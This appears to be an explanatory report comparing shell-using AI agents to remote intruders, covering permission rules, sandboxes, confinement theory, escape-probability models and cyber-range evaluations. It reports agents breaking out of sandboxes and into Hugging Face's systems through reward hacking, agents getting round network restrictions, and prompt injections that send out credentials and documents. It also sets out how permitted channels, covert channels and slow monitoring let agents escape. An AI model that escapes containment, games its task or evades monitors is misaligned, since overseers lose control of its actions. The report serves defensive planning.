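# AI agents compared with remote intruders: why agents with shell access are hard to contain

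## What is being compared: an agent with a shell and a remote intruder

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. Many agents act through a shell, a text interface that lets a user or program run almost any command the computer allows. Programmers use such agents to write and repair software, and some companies have begun using them to manage servers.

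An agent with a shell is in much the same position as a remote intruder, a person who controls a computer from elsewhere without its owner's permission. Both send commands to a machine and read the output. The remote-operator analogy is the claim that, because of this similarity, anyone who deploys such an agent should plan for it as they would for a capable remote intruder who works continuously.

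### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex CLI, a coding agent that OpenAI released in April 2025. A program on the user's machine, the harness, builds a prompt, which is the text the model will read. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools (including a shell), the name of the current folder and the user's request. The harness sends the prompt over the internet to the provider's servers, where the model generates a reply. The reply is either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

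Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a rival coding agent, gives the example of a programmer who types "fix the failing tests". The model first requests a run of the test suite. The harness runs the tests on the programmer's laptop and returns the error messages. The model then searches for the relevant source files, reads them, requests an edit, and has the tests run again to check the repair. The programmer hasn't named any files or commands. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin.

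Throughout, the model stays in the provider's data centre, while its commands run on the laptop. Only text travels between the two. This is the usual arrangement, though a user can also point Codex at a model on the same machine. The harness can also run on a different machine from the one it controls. In June 2026 the software researcher Monperrus described a prototype whose tools each open a connection to a distant computer over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, then run a command there and return the output. The model receives the same text as it would in a local session. The model, the harness and the controlled machine can then be in three different places, with the harness connecting to the controlled machine the same way a system administrator working from home would.

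### What a shell allows

The design note *wasm agent* describes the shell as a "general-purpose machine" with full access to files, the network and the environment (settings that running programs can read, often including passwords). Anthropic presents this access to customers as an advantage: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents also run commands with the permissions of the user who started them. The agent can therefore read, delete, install or connect to anything the user can, unless something else prevents it.

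Restricting an agent to a list of permitted commands does not reliably contain it, because a rule matches the text of a command and the same action can be written in many ways. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow a command, forbid it, or make the program ask first. Anthropic warns in its documentation that patterns which try to constrain a command's arguments "are fragile", and that a rule forbidding a program "isn't a security boundary around the program". The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* give an example in which a rule stops the agent's file-reading tool from opening a folder of private keys, but the shell can still print the same files.

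The other weakness is that commands start programs and programs can do anything, which better patterns would not fix. A programmer who tires of approving the test command may tell Claude Code to stop asking about it. But the agent also edits the files that determine what the tests do, so permission to run the tests is in effect permission to run any code the agent has written. NVIDIA points out that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, and that once a command has started another process, the harness cannot see into that process or control it.

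A rule can remove the shell altogether. The prototype in *wasm agent* does roughly this, and lets the agent execute only small programs that it has compiled to WebAssembly, a format that runs apart from the rest of the computer. This gives up much of what people want a coding agent for. A list cannot easily describe a partial shell that is useful for open-ended work and still harmless.

The UT Austin slides distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask permission, two questions that permission systems tend to blur. Requiring the agent to ask can fail because people who see many requests start to approve them without reading them. The instructor's own settings, which the slides reproduce with a warning not to copy them, approve every shell command in advance except about twenty forbidden ones. He relies on backups and on reading the changes afterwards.

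### Sandboxes and the routes out of them

The operating system can limit an agent more firmly with a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the software inside it can reach. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* explains that Claude Code checks permission rules inside its own process, whereas the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces the sandbox on each shell command and on everything that command starts. The sandbox's restrictions therefore apply however the command is worded.

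Sandboxes differ in strength. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. Podala Narasimha (2026) notes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single flaw in that kernel is enough for an escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including the kernel, which puts another layer between the agent and the host. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines, or lightweight versions of them, for this reason.

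Egress is the traffic that leaves an environment and the routes it can take out. NVIDIA lists egress control as mandatory because an open connection lets stolen data out and can give an outsider remote control. Yet few useful agents can work without any connection. Codex blocks network access by default, but UT Austin tells students to turn it on because software installation fails without it.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes the same difficulty with virtual machines. The person in charge wants to see the agent's screen, move files in and out and, almost certainly, give it some network access. Each of these needs software shared by the virtual machine and its host. In OpenAI's research environment, according to its technical report of August 2026, agents worked in containers with a shell, a browser and a package installer, and fetched software from an internal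 copy of the public package collections instead of the internet. This compromise kept one narrow service open so that the work could go on, and the agents' main way out in July 2026 ran through that service.

### Where an intruder starts and where an agent starts

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what human intruders do. It sorts their actions by purpose into fifteen "tactics" for company networks. The current edition, from October 2026, covers 182 groups and 61 campaigns, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Real intrusions skip and repeat steps, but their usual course is easy to describe.

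The intruder studies the target and finds a way in, which gives a foothold, a first point of control inside the system. From there the intruder explores and collects account names and passwords. The first account often has few privileges. According to CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, intruders can enter and look around without special privileges, but they need higher ones to reach their goals. They then use one machine or account to reach others, which is called lateral movement. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* adds that intruders may install their own tools for this step, or may use valid credentials with the programs already on the system, which can be harder to notice. Finally, they remove data or damage it.

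An agent enters this sequence partway through.

| Stage | Human intruder | Agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Has to find a way in | Receives an account and a shell from the deployer |
| Exploration | Maps files, programs and the network | Reads and searches files as part of the job |
| Credentials | Steals names and passwords | May find keys and tokens that the user left within reach |
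| More privileges | Often starts low and has to climb | Starts with the user's permissions, sometimes an administrator's |
| Lateral movement | Needs credentials and a connection | Needs the same, and may hold both for its task |
| Removal of data | Needs a route out | Needs the same, and may have one for downloads |

The row on credentials matters because an agent often starts with access keys that an intruder might spend days looking for. Developers' machines commonly hold keys for cloud services and other computers, and NVIDIA observes that sandboxed processes often inherit them even when the task does not require them.

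For the same reason, an agent has less to do than an intruder under other items in MITRE's catalogue. It doesn't need to disguise its presence as an intruder does, because its presence is authorised. Intruders also have to maintain a channel for sending commands to the machine. The agent's equivalent is the harness's connection to the model, which even a strict network policy usually leaves open. For example, Podala Narasimha's sample policy blocks nearly all outgoing traffic but permits the model's address.

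Defences at the point of entry, such as login checks and phishing filters, therefore do nothing about an agent that the deployer has let in, so only controls that act after entry matter. The foothold's usefulness still depends on where the deployer runs the agent. A senior engineer's laptop is a much better starting point for an intrusion than a new virtual machine with no credentials.

### The analogy in two statements

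Trail of Bits stated the analogy most directly, in an August 2026 post whose author had told a model to escape from a virtual machine. The model did so three times, and the post concludes that "you should treat such agents as an advanced persistent threat". The term usually refers to well-resourced human groups, often working for governments, that pursue a chosen target over a long period. NIST, the American standards institute, defines such an adversary in *advanced persistent threats* as one that has sophisticated expertise and significant resources, pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended time, adapts to defenders' resistance, and is determined to keep up the effort. In September, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) that containment by virtual machine "won't work", and passed on the firm's conclusion.

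The second statement comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, agents it was testing broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds in a straight line, or is held back by the limits of human attention and coordination.

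Trail of Bits models the agent on a strong human adversary, while OpenAI treats the human adversary as a minimum and asks planners to stop relying on human limits. OpenAI's sentence is also about attacks in general, including those by criminals who use agents deliberately, so applying it to an agent working for its own deployer requires a further inference. OpenAI also qualifies its warning, saying that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that familiar measures, such as granting the least privilege possible, remain vital.

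Both statements came from situations unlike ordinary office use. In one, a tester had asked for an escape. In the other, the tasks required working attacks on software, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards used in its products. Both cases also involved OpenAI's models, so they are not fully independent evidence about agents in general.

### Five claims inside the analogy

Comparing an agent to a remote intruder implies that the agent has the same means of action, comparable skill, greater endurance, the ability to work in parallel, and hostile intent. Any of these five claims could be false even if the others are true.

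An agent with a shell has the same means of action as a remote intruder, and this follows almost directly from the agent's design. A shell accepts the same commands from a model as from a person, and valid credentials work for both. This is untrue only where the deployer has withheld the shell or tightly confined it, which anyone can check by examining the deployment.

An agent with a shell may not know how to get from a limited account to an administrator's. Whether agents are as skilled as intruders has to be measured, and the answer changes with each model. The relevant evidence is what agents achieve when someone asks them to break out or break in, and which defences they face.

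Software does not sleep, but an agent's endurance may still be limited because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task exceeds that limit. Harnesses handle this by compaction. Bolin explains that when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute and continues. Details can be lost in this step, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may lose instructions from early in a session. It is therefore unclear whether an agent still makes progress after many hours, and to what extent money or a token budget (a cap on the text it may generate) stops it first.

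Claude Code already supports parallel work. It can hand parts of a job to subagents, each with its own history, and a user can run several sessions at once. In an intrusion, it matters most whether the copies help one another. OpenAI reports that its agents shared discoveries and built on one another's progress, which isolated attempts could not do.

Of the five, hostile intent is the least accurate as a general description. NIST's definition assumes an adversary that intends to steal information or undermine an organisation. OpenAI attributes the July behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. Hostility can also come from a third party through prompt injection, where an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user.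 Or an agent may make a mistake.

### Planning for an intruder without assuming one

A threat model is a document that states what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, what that party can do, and which defences the organisation relies on. It covers what the party could do, whether or not anyone expects them to do it, so security planners can set aside the question of intent. For example, a company can require two signatures on large payments without suspecting its accountant of theft.

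Podala Narasimha works through a threat model for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. The things to protect include running services, credentials, confidential data and the audit trail. Narasimha trusts the host's kernel and the programs that enforce policy, but not the model, the text it has read or the code it writes. The central assumption is "We grant the attacker the agent." The list of adversaries nevertheless ends with "benign failure", where a model error or a runaway loop does harm without an attacker, and the same access restrictions have to cover that case. The paper is a single-author design argument and reports no measurements of how well the design works.

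*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reaches a similar position by drawing on operating system security. An operating system should stay secure however its users behave, and the paper argues that an agent's protections should likewise hold even after an attacker has gained control of the model. The argument relies on the judgement that making models resist such attacks looks infeasible for the foreseeable future. Readers who expect more from model training have less reason to accept the conclusion in full.

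Another reason to plan this way does not depend on that judgement. The analogy covers any agent with shell access, whatever model it uses. A Claude Code user can change models mid-session with one short command, and a Codex user can direct the harness to a different provider, but the agent can still reach the same files, keys and network routes. A plan that relies on one model's good behaviour may therefore stop working even if nobody has changed the security settings.

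The objection to this comparison is that a small model that loses its way after ten commands does not resemble an advanced persistent threat, and that isolating it as if it did wastes effort and makes it less useful. But while skill and inclination affect how likely harm is, access determines how bad it can get, and access is the one of the three that the deployer controls directly.

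## The theoretical argument: many attempts against an imperfect boundary

A deployer who plans for an agent as they would for an intruder still has to decide how much to rely on the sandbox. The theoretical reason for caution is that an agent needs some connection to the outside to be useful and, because it does not tire, can test that connection many times. Computer scientists described the problem with such connections long before language models existed.

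### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program on confidential data without letting it pass the data on. He imagined a customer using a service written by someone else. The customer can already stop the service from opening other files, but the service has to see the data it works on, and the service's owner may want that data too. A leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike bad work, which shows up as wrong answers.

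The service might leak information by writing a file where its owner can collect it or by sending a message to another program. It might also hide information in the bill, which the owner has to receive. A strict format for bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it requires more far-reaching measures. The service could also vary its workload so that another program on the same computer can read a signal from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this kind of route a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information at all.

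A program cannot leak if it keeps no memory between uses and never calls another program. Lampson called this restriction total isolation and rejected it as "quite impractical", since even an ordinary request to the operating system counts as a call. His weaker rule lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or if the customer trusts it. The operating system serves every program on the machine, so the customer cannot confine it and has to trust it.

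A service shared by several parties can leak information between them through storage that one party can write and another can read, or through effects of one party's use that another can observe. To deserve customers' trust, its designers have to list and block every such channel. Lampson argued that they could, because the number of channels is large but finite. However, he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. Blocking covert channels may also require the operating system to slow a program down to hide its effects. Customers who will not accept the slowdown can instead limit how much information gets through.

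### Why a useful agent's boundary is never empty

An agent with a shell breaks the rule of total isolation as soon as it starts work. It keeps a history of what it has done, often leaves notes for later sessions, and constantly calls other programs. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agents, accepts that they legitimately need to reach the model provider, public software collections and documentation servers, so the sandbox has to allow these connections while blocking an attacker's machines. Its threat model excludes kernel flaws and side channels, which reveal information through effects such as timing. Lampson worried only about information getting out, but an agent's requests can also change things on other machines, so the connections it is allowed matter more.

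*Kairos* (2026), a monitor that checks everything an agent does to files and the network, assumes that the channels it watches are the only ones. It also treats the connection to the model provider as internal and assumes that the provider does not cooperate with an attacker. A deployer can drop the assumption about the provider by running the model inside the boundary, but not when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. In Lampson's terms, the provider is then a program that the deployer cannot confine and has to trust.

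A permitted connection may also allow more than the deployer intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send a user's documents to an outsider's Anthropic account. The egress filter let this traffic through because the product must reach Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic now checks whose credentials each request carries, and suggests treating a permitted address as a "capability grant", since the agent gains every function available at that address.

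*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces the July 2026 breakout at OpenAI to a similar gap in the shared package service, which could send requests that the agents could not send directly. The service also let supposedly isolated agents in separate runs communicate through shared writable storage, which Lampson had listed among his main categories of leak. The paper recommends complete mediation, in which a monitor checks every request that crosses the boundary, including those sent through another service. The monitor also needs protection from the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined four popular general-purpose agents and found that all of them controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed untrusted input.

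Lampson's easier option, limiting the amount of leakage, offers less protection when the program can choose what to leak. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a capable agent can use a tiny channel to leak the most damaging fact available. Revealing whether a person has a particular diagnosis takes one bit. A low limit therefore prevents wholesale copying of a large database but may do little to protect a single sensitive answer. The argument requires a receiver who already knows which question the bit answers, so it applies better to cooperating agents than to one working alone.

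An opening in the boundary does not necessarily let the agent escape. A package service that checks every request properly may give the agent only packages. The theoretical argument therefore holds only if an attempt also has some chance of getting past the checks.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt to cross the boundary succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

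1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a person who gives up after 20 attempts succeeds about 2% of the time. An agent that makes 1,000 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. An agent that makes 3,000 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. These probabilities and attempt counts are illustrative, not measured from any real sandbox.

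By this formula, keeping the total risk over 1,000 attempts below 1% requires a p of at most about one in 100,000, which is a hundred times smaller than the value above. A rate that low is hard to demonstrate by testing, since a tester would need to see several hundred thousand attempts fail to be reasonably confident of it.

The calculation also applies to a check that catches most but not all bad actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to approve or block actions, stops roughly 83% of "overeager" behaviour before it takes effect. If misses were independent, an agent that overstepped four times would get at least one action through about 53% of the time.

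### The race between success and detection

The argument so far assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. In practice, any attempt could alert the defenders. Suppose they notice each attempt with probability q and, when they do, stop the agent at once. Let S be the probability that the agent succeeds before they stop it.

The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q) it neither succeeds nor attracts attention, and the agent is back where it started, with the same chance S as before. This gives

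S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

and, after moving the terms that contain S to one side,

S = p / (p + q − pq)

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, S is 0.001 / 0.01099, or about 9%. This counts an attempt that both succeeds and attracts attention as a success, but counting it as a failure barely changes the result.

Continuing for longer now helps the agent much less, because the defenders will usually notice something within the first few hundred attempts. Its chance of success stays at 9% however long it continues. That chance depends on the ratio of p to q. Running more copies of the agent does not change it if one alarm stops all of them. If the defenders have to catch each copy separately, the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is about 61%.

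An instant stop is unrealistic. Someone has to see the alarm, understand it and find a way to shut the agent down. The response delay is the time between the first sign of unwanted activity and the moment it stops. Suppose the agent can make d more attempts in that time. It fails overall only if the defenders notice it before it has succeeded, which has probability 1 − S, and all d further attempts also fail. Its chance of success is then

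1 − (1 − S)(1 − p)^d

For a delay of 500 attempts, this is 1 − 0.909 × 0.606, or about 45%. In the table, p and q stay the same and only the delay changes.

| Further attempts before the stop | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 88% |

The formula measures the delay in attempts, but defenders experience it in minutes, so the agent's speed matters. At one attempt a minute, 500 attempts take a little over eight hours, about the length of an unmonitored night. Ten copies working in parallel make the same 500 attempts in 50 minutes. An alarm system that was fast enough for a human intruder may therefore be too slow for a group of agents, even if it detects just as much. How long defenders take has to be estimated from actual cases, such as the July 2026 intrusion.

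The detection rate is also hard to know. Lampson's remark that leaks leave no trace still applies when an agent misuses a connection it is allowed to use. Anthropic observes that after hidden instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Isolation can make detection harder. Companies considering Claude Cowork asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and the reason was that the agent's isolation also blocked the software. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but says this is not the same as live monitoring.

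Suppose a stronger sandbox halves p to 0.0005 but also cuts q to a quarter of its value, 0.0025. If the agent is stopped as soon as it is detected, the formula gives a persistent agent a 17% chance of getting out before anyone notices, up from 9%. The stronger sandbox still helps against an agent that makes only a few attempts, but against one that never gives up, it also needs better monitoring to offset the drop in q.

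### When attempts are not independent

The assumption that every attempt has the same chance is convenient but doubtful. A particular sandbox in a particular configuration may have a flaw that the agent can use, or it may have none. Suppose that a share s of sandboxes has such a flaw, and that each attempt against one of these succeeds with probability r. Across all the sandboxes, the chance of success within n attempts is

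s × [1 − (1 − r)^n]

This approaches s and never exceeds it. If s is 0.2 and r is 0.005, the average chance on the first attempt is 0.001, as before. But after 1,000 attempts only about 20% of the agents have escaped, compared with 63% under independence, and after a million attempts the figure is still 20%. More generally, if the chance differs between sandboxes and agents do not improve with practice, putting the average chance into the simple formula overstates the chance of escape over repeated attempts.

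That is less comforting for a deployer with one sandbox. If the sandbox has a usable flaw, a persistent agent will almost certainly find it, and the 20% describes only the deployer's uncertainty about whether such a flaw exists. Companies that use the same sandbox product with the same settings also share its flaws, so one discovery may affect all of them. The same problem applies to detection. A monitor that cannot recognise a certain kind of attempt will probably miss it the hundredth time as well, in which case q is close to zero for the attempts that matter most.

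Earlier attempts can also make later ones more likely to succeed. An agent may learn from an error message, and copies that share discoveries can avoid repeating one another's failures. The simple formula may then understate the risk. Which effect is stronger depends on the agent and the boundary, and controlled tests with larger token budgets can help measure this.

### Evidence from repeated attacks on models

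The best published success rates for single and repeated attempts come from prompt injection, where each attempt is one attack and succeeds if the model obeys the hidden instructions. These rates cannot be used as p for a sandbox because they measure attacks on a model rather than its escape from a sandbox. They do show how well the independence assumption holds when tested.

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in a 19-scenario test from the security company Gray Swan. After 100 adaptive attempts, the success rate was 6.0% when the model reasoned at length before acting and 4.8% when it did not, according to Anthropic's system card (safety report) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%.

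The gap suggests that the success rate levels off with repeated attempts, but rounding could explain it. If the single-attempt rate were really 0.05%, 100 independent attempts would have a 4.9% chance of at least one success. Tests with more precise figures are more informative, and the table compares their results with the prediction. The coding and computer-use results are for models reasoning at length, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

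| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Independence predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.7, coding | 2.34% | 200 | 99% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7, computer use | 0.46% | 200 | 60% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

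The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5, an earlier model. The figures are close to the prediction after ten attempts and far below it after 100, as would be expected if attackers quickly succeed in the weak scenarios and then keep failing in the others.

The result for Opus 5 shows the cause most clearly. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, an attacking program made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. About 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed, so the overall average of 0.54% is misleading for every scenario. With so few scenarios, one more breached scenario would have doubled the share breached from 7.1%. But if each attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, about nine scenarios would have been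 breached instead of one.

An internal exercise at Anthropic showed the same dependence in an attack that usually succeeded. In February 2026 a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt disguised as routine work. Anthropic then ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent out the requested credentials 24 times, so luck mattered very little once the prompt worked. The instructions were less suspect than text hidden in a file would have been because they came directly from the user.

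These tests deliberately favor the attacker. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. An agent inside a sandbox has one advantage over these attackers, which is that it can examine its surroundings directly.

### What tirelessness changes

An intruder who has failed 200 times has spent days and risked exposure, and may reasonably choose an easier target. An agent does not tire, and each further attempt uses only some computing time and tokens, so n is larger. Agents can also work in parallel more easily, because starting another copy does not require finding and training another skilled person. More copies make more attempts per hour, which matters most during the response delay.

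This argument applies only to agents that try to get past the boundary. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tried to get round a network restriction during evaluations in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and occasionally succeeded. A rate just under that limit would produce nearly a thousand attempts across ten million outputs, spread over many separate sessions. A large deployment can therefore accumulate attempts even if they are rare in any one task and no single agent is persistent.

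Repeated attempts help an agent only if there is a path to find. If a deployer never puts a password inside the sandbox, the agent cannot find it there, however many times it tries. Anthropic uses this approach in Claude Cowork, which keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. The protection works the same way whether the threat is a careless user, an outside attacker or the model itself. The agent could still get the password by another route, such as breaking out of the virtual machine.

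It is hard to show by testing that no path exists. In the coding tests, the same attacking program that often succeeded against Opus 4.7 failed in all 8,000 attempts against Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, while that model was reasoning at length. If every attempt had the same chance of success, this result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 2,700, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 1,000 new attempts would succeed at least once about 31% of the time.

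The alternative is to establish it by design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* addresses the objection that no system can contain a sufficiently capable model. It points to the specific failures in July 2026, which a better-designed package service could have prevented. The paper also argues that explicit rules have an advantage over trained behaviour: if enforcement works correctly, adding a restriction never permits something that was already forbidden. This is a good answer to the claim that the July breakout proves containment hopeless, but it does not show that designers can find every path in a large shared service. Lampson doubted that they could, and the paper acknowledges that it is difficult.

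People disagree about how many undiscovered paths remain. Discussing Mythos Preview in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security specialist Alex Stamos described an optimistic case in which software contains a "huge but finite pool of flaws" that people can find and fix. In his pessimistic case, each new model finds kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. The share of sandboxes with a usable flaw would then rise with each model release, even if their owners had changed nothing.

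## Controlled tests of ability, endurance and inclination

Whether an agent gets past a boundary depends on how often its attempts work (ability), how long it keeps trying (endurance) and whether it tries at all (inclination). Testers can measure ability and endurance by telling an agent to attack something and recording how far it gets. This doesn't measure inclination, because an agent that breaks into a network on request may never do so unasked. To measure inclination, testers have to give the agent another goal and see whether it oversteps its limits to reach it.

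### Intrusions into simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its shorter exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. A real intrusion links many such steps across several machines, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. In its first two ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, much like an agent whose deployer has given it a shell.

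One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of a whole company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

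AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. The newer version also finished the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per version, the improvement on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had finished either range before April.

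AISI had planted a route through these early ranges and left out most defences. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates a company with separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated machine for administrators, and automated protection software. The agent's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research network's Windows machines.

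AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the newest results, from 1 December. Both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
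| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. Even that would be high against a network that follows much of the standard security advice. AISI also reports that the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

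The range was still easier than AISI intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a configuration mistake let agents reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. This makes the test a weaker model of an outside attacker, but it matters less for a deployed agent, which starts inside the network. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it worked poorly in the simulation, and had not installed the latest security updates. The network was small, had no real users, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations now use to manage accounts.

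Agents have done less well against the best-protected individual products. Irregular, a security company that evaluates models, sets challenges on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any at the top level. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. One likely reason for the contrast with Zero Energy is that a network offers far more possible routes of attack than a single hardened product.

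AISI has also had several recent models attack its own staging environment, a copy of its working systems that has the same defences and is used to test changes. AISI reports that all of them found weaknesses worth repairing. The models' skill therefore extends beyond networks that testers built as targets, although finding a weakness is only part of an intrusion.

AISI tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe the public products. They are more relevant to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards. AISI found that open-weight models were closer to the best closed models than in 2025, when they had trailed by 6 to 10 months, but cautioned that they might not repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

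### Escapes from sandboxes

Other testers have told agents to break out of their sandboxes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container escape tasks with planted weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of its runs, and within months Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once.

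The Trail of Bits agent had also been told to escape. Its longest attempt lasted about 12 hours, and one of its three counted successes was a crash of the host rather than a finished escape. It did not escape a virtual machine designed to expose as little code as possible to attack.

The two tests score crashes in opposite ways. SandboxEscapeBench counts a crash as a failure, because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's work. This is the more useful rule for a deployer worried about stolen data, but a crash already harms a deployer who mainly needs to keep a service running.

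### Agents beside professional testers

AISI's 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is an estimate of how long people would need. In late 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues compared agents with people directly in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten penetration testers, specialists whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, searched a live university network of about 8,000 computers. Six existing agents and ARTEMIS, a new system that directs many subagents at once, searched the same network.

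ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct, but the professionals made fewer false reports. It also had more trouble than a person would with tasks that required a graphical interface. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, against about $60 for a professional.

Existing agents such as Codex did worse than most of the professionals. The harness can therefore matter a great deal, and a test with a simple one may underestimate what the same model could do in a better one. The ranking is based on ten professionals and one network, so it does not establish how agents compare with the profession in general. The trial also did not test whether agents could stay hidden, because the university's IT staff knew about it and let through activity they would normally have blocked.

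More recent comparisons use separate exercises instead of a shared live network. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It uses these times to calculate the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks rated at eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and AISI has only a few timed human runs for them. But the longest task is rated at 12 hours, so AISI can no longer use the collection to find where the strongest models begin to fail.

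### What a larger token budget buys

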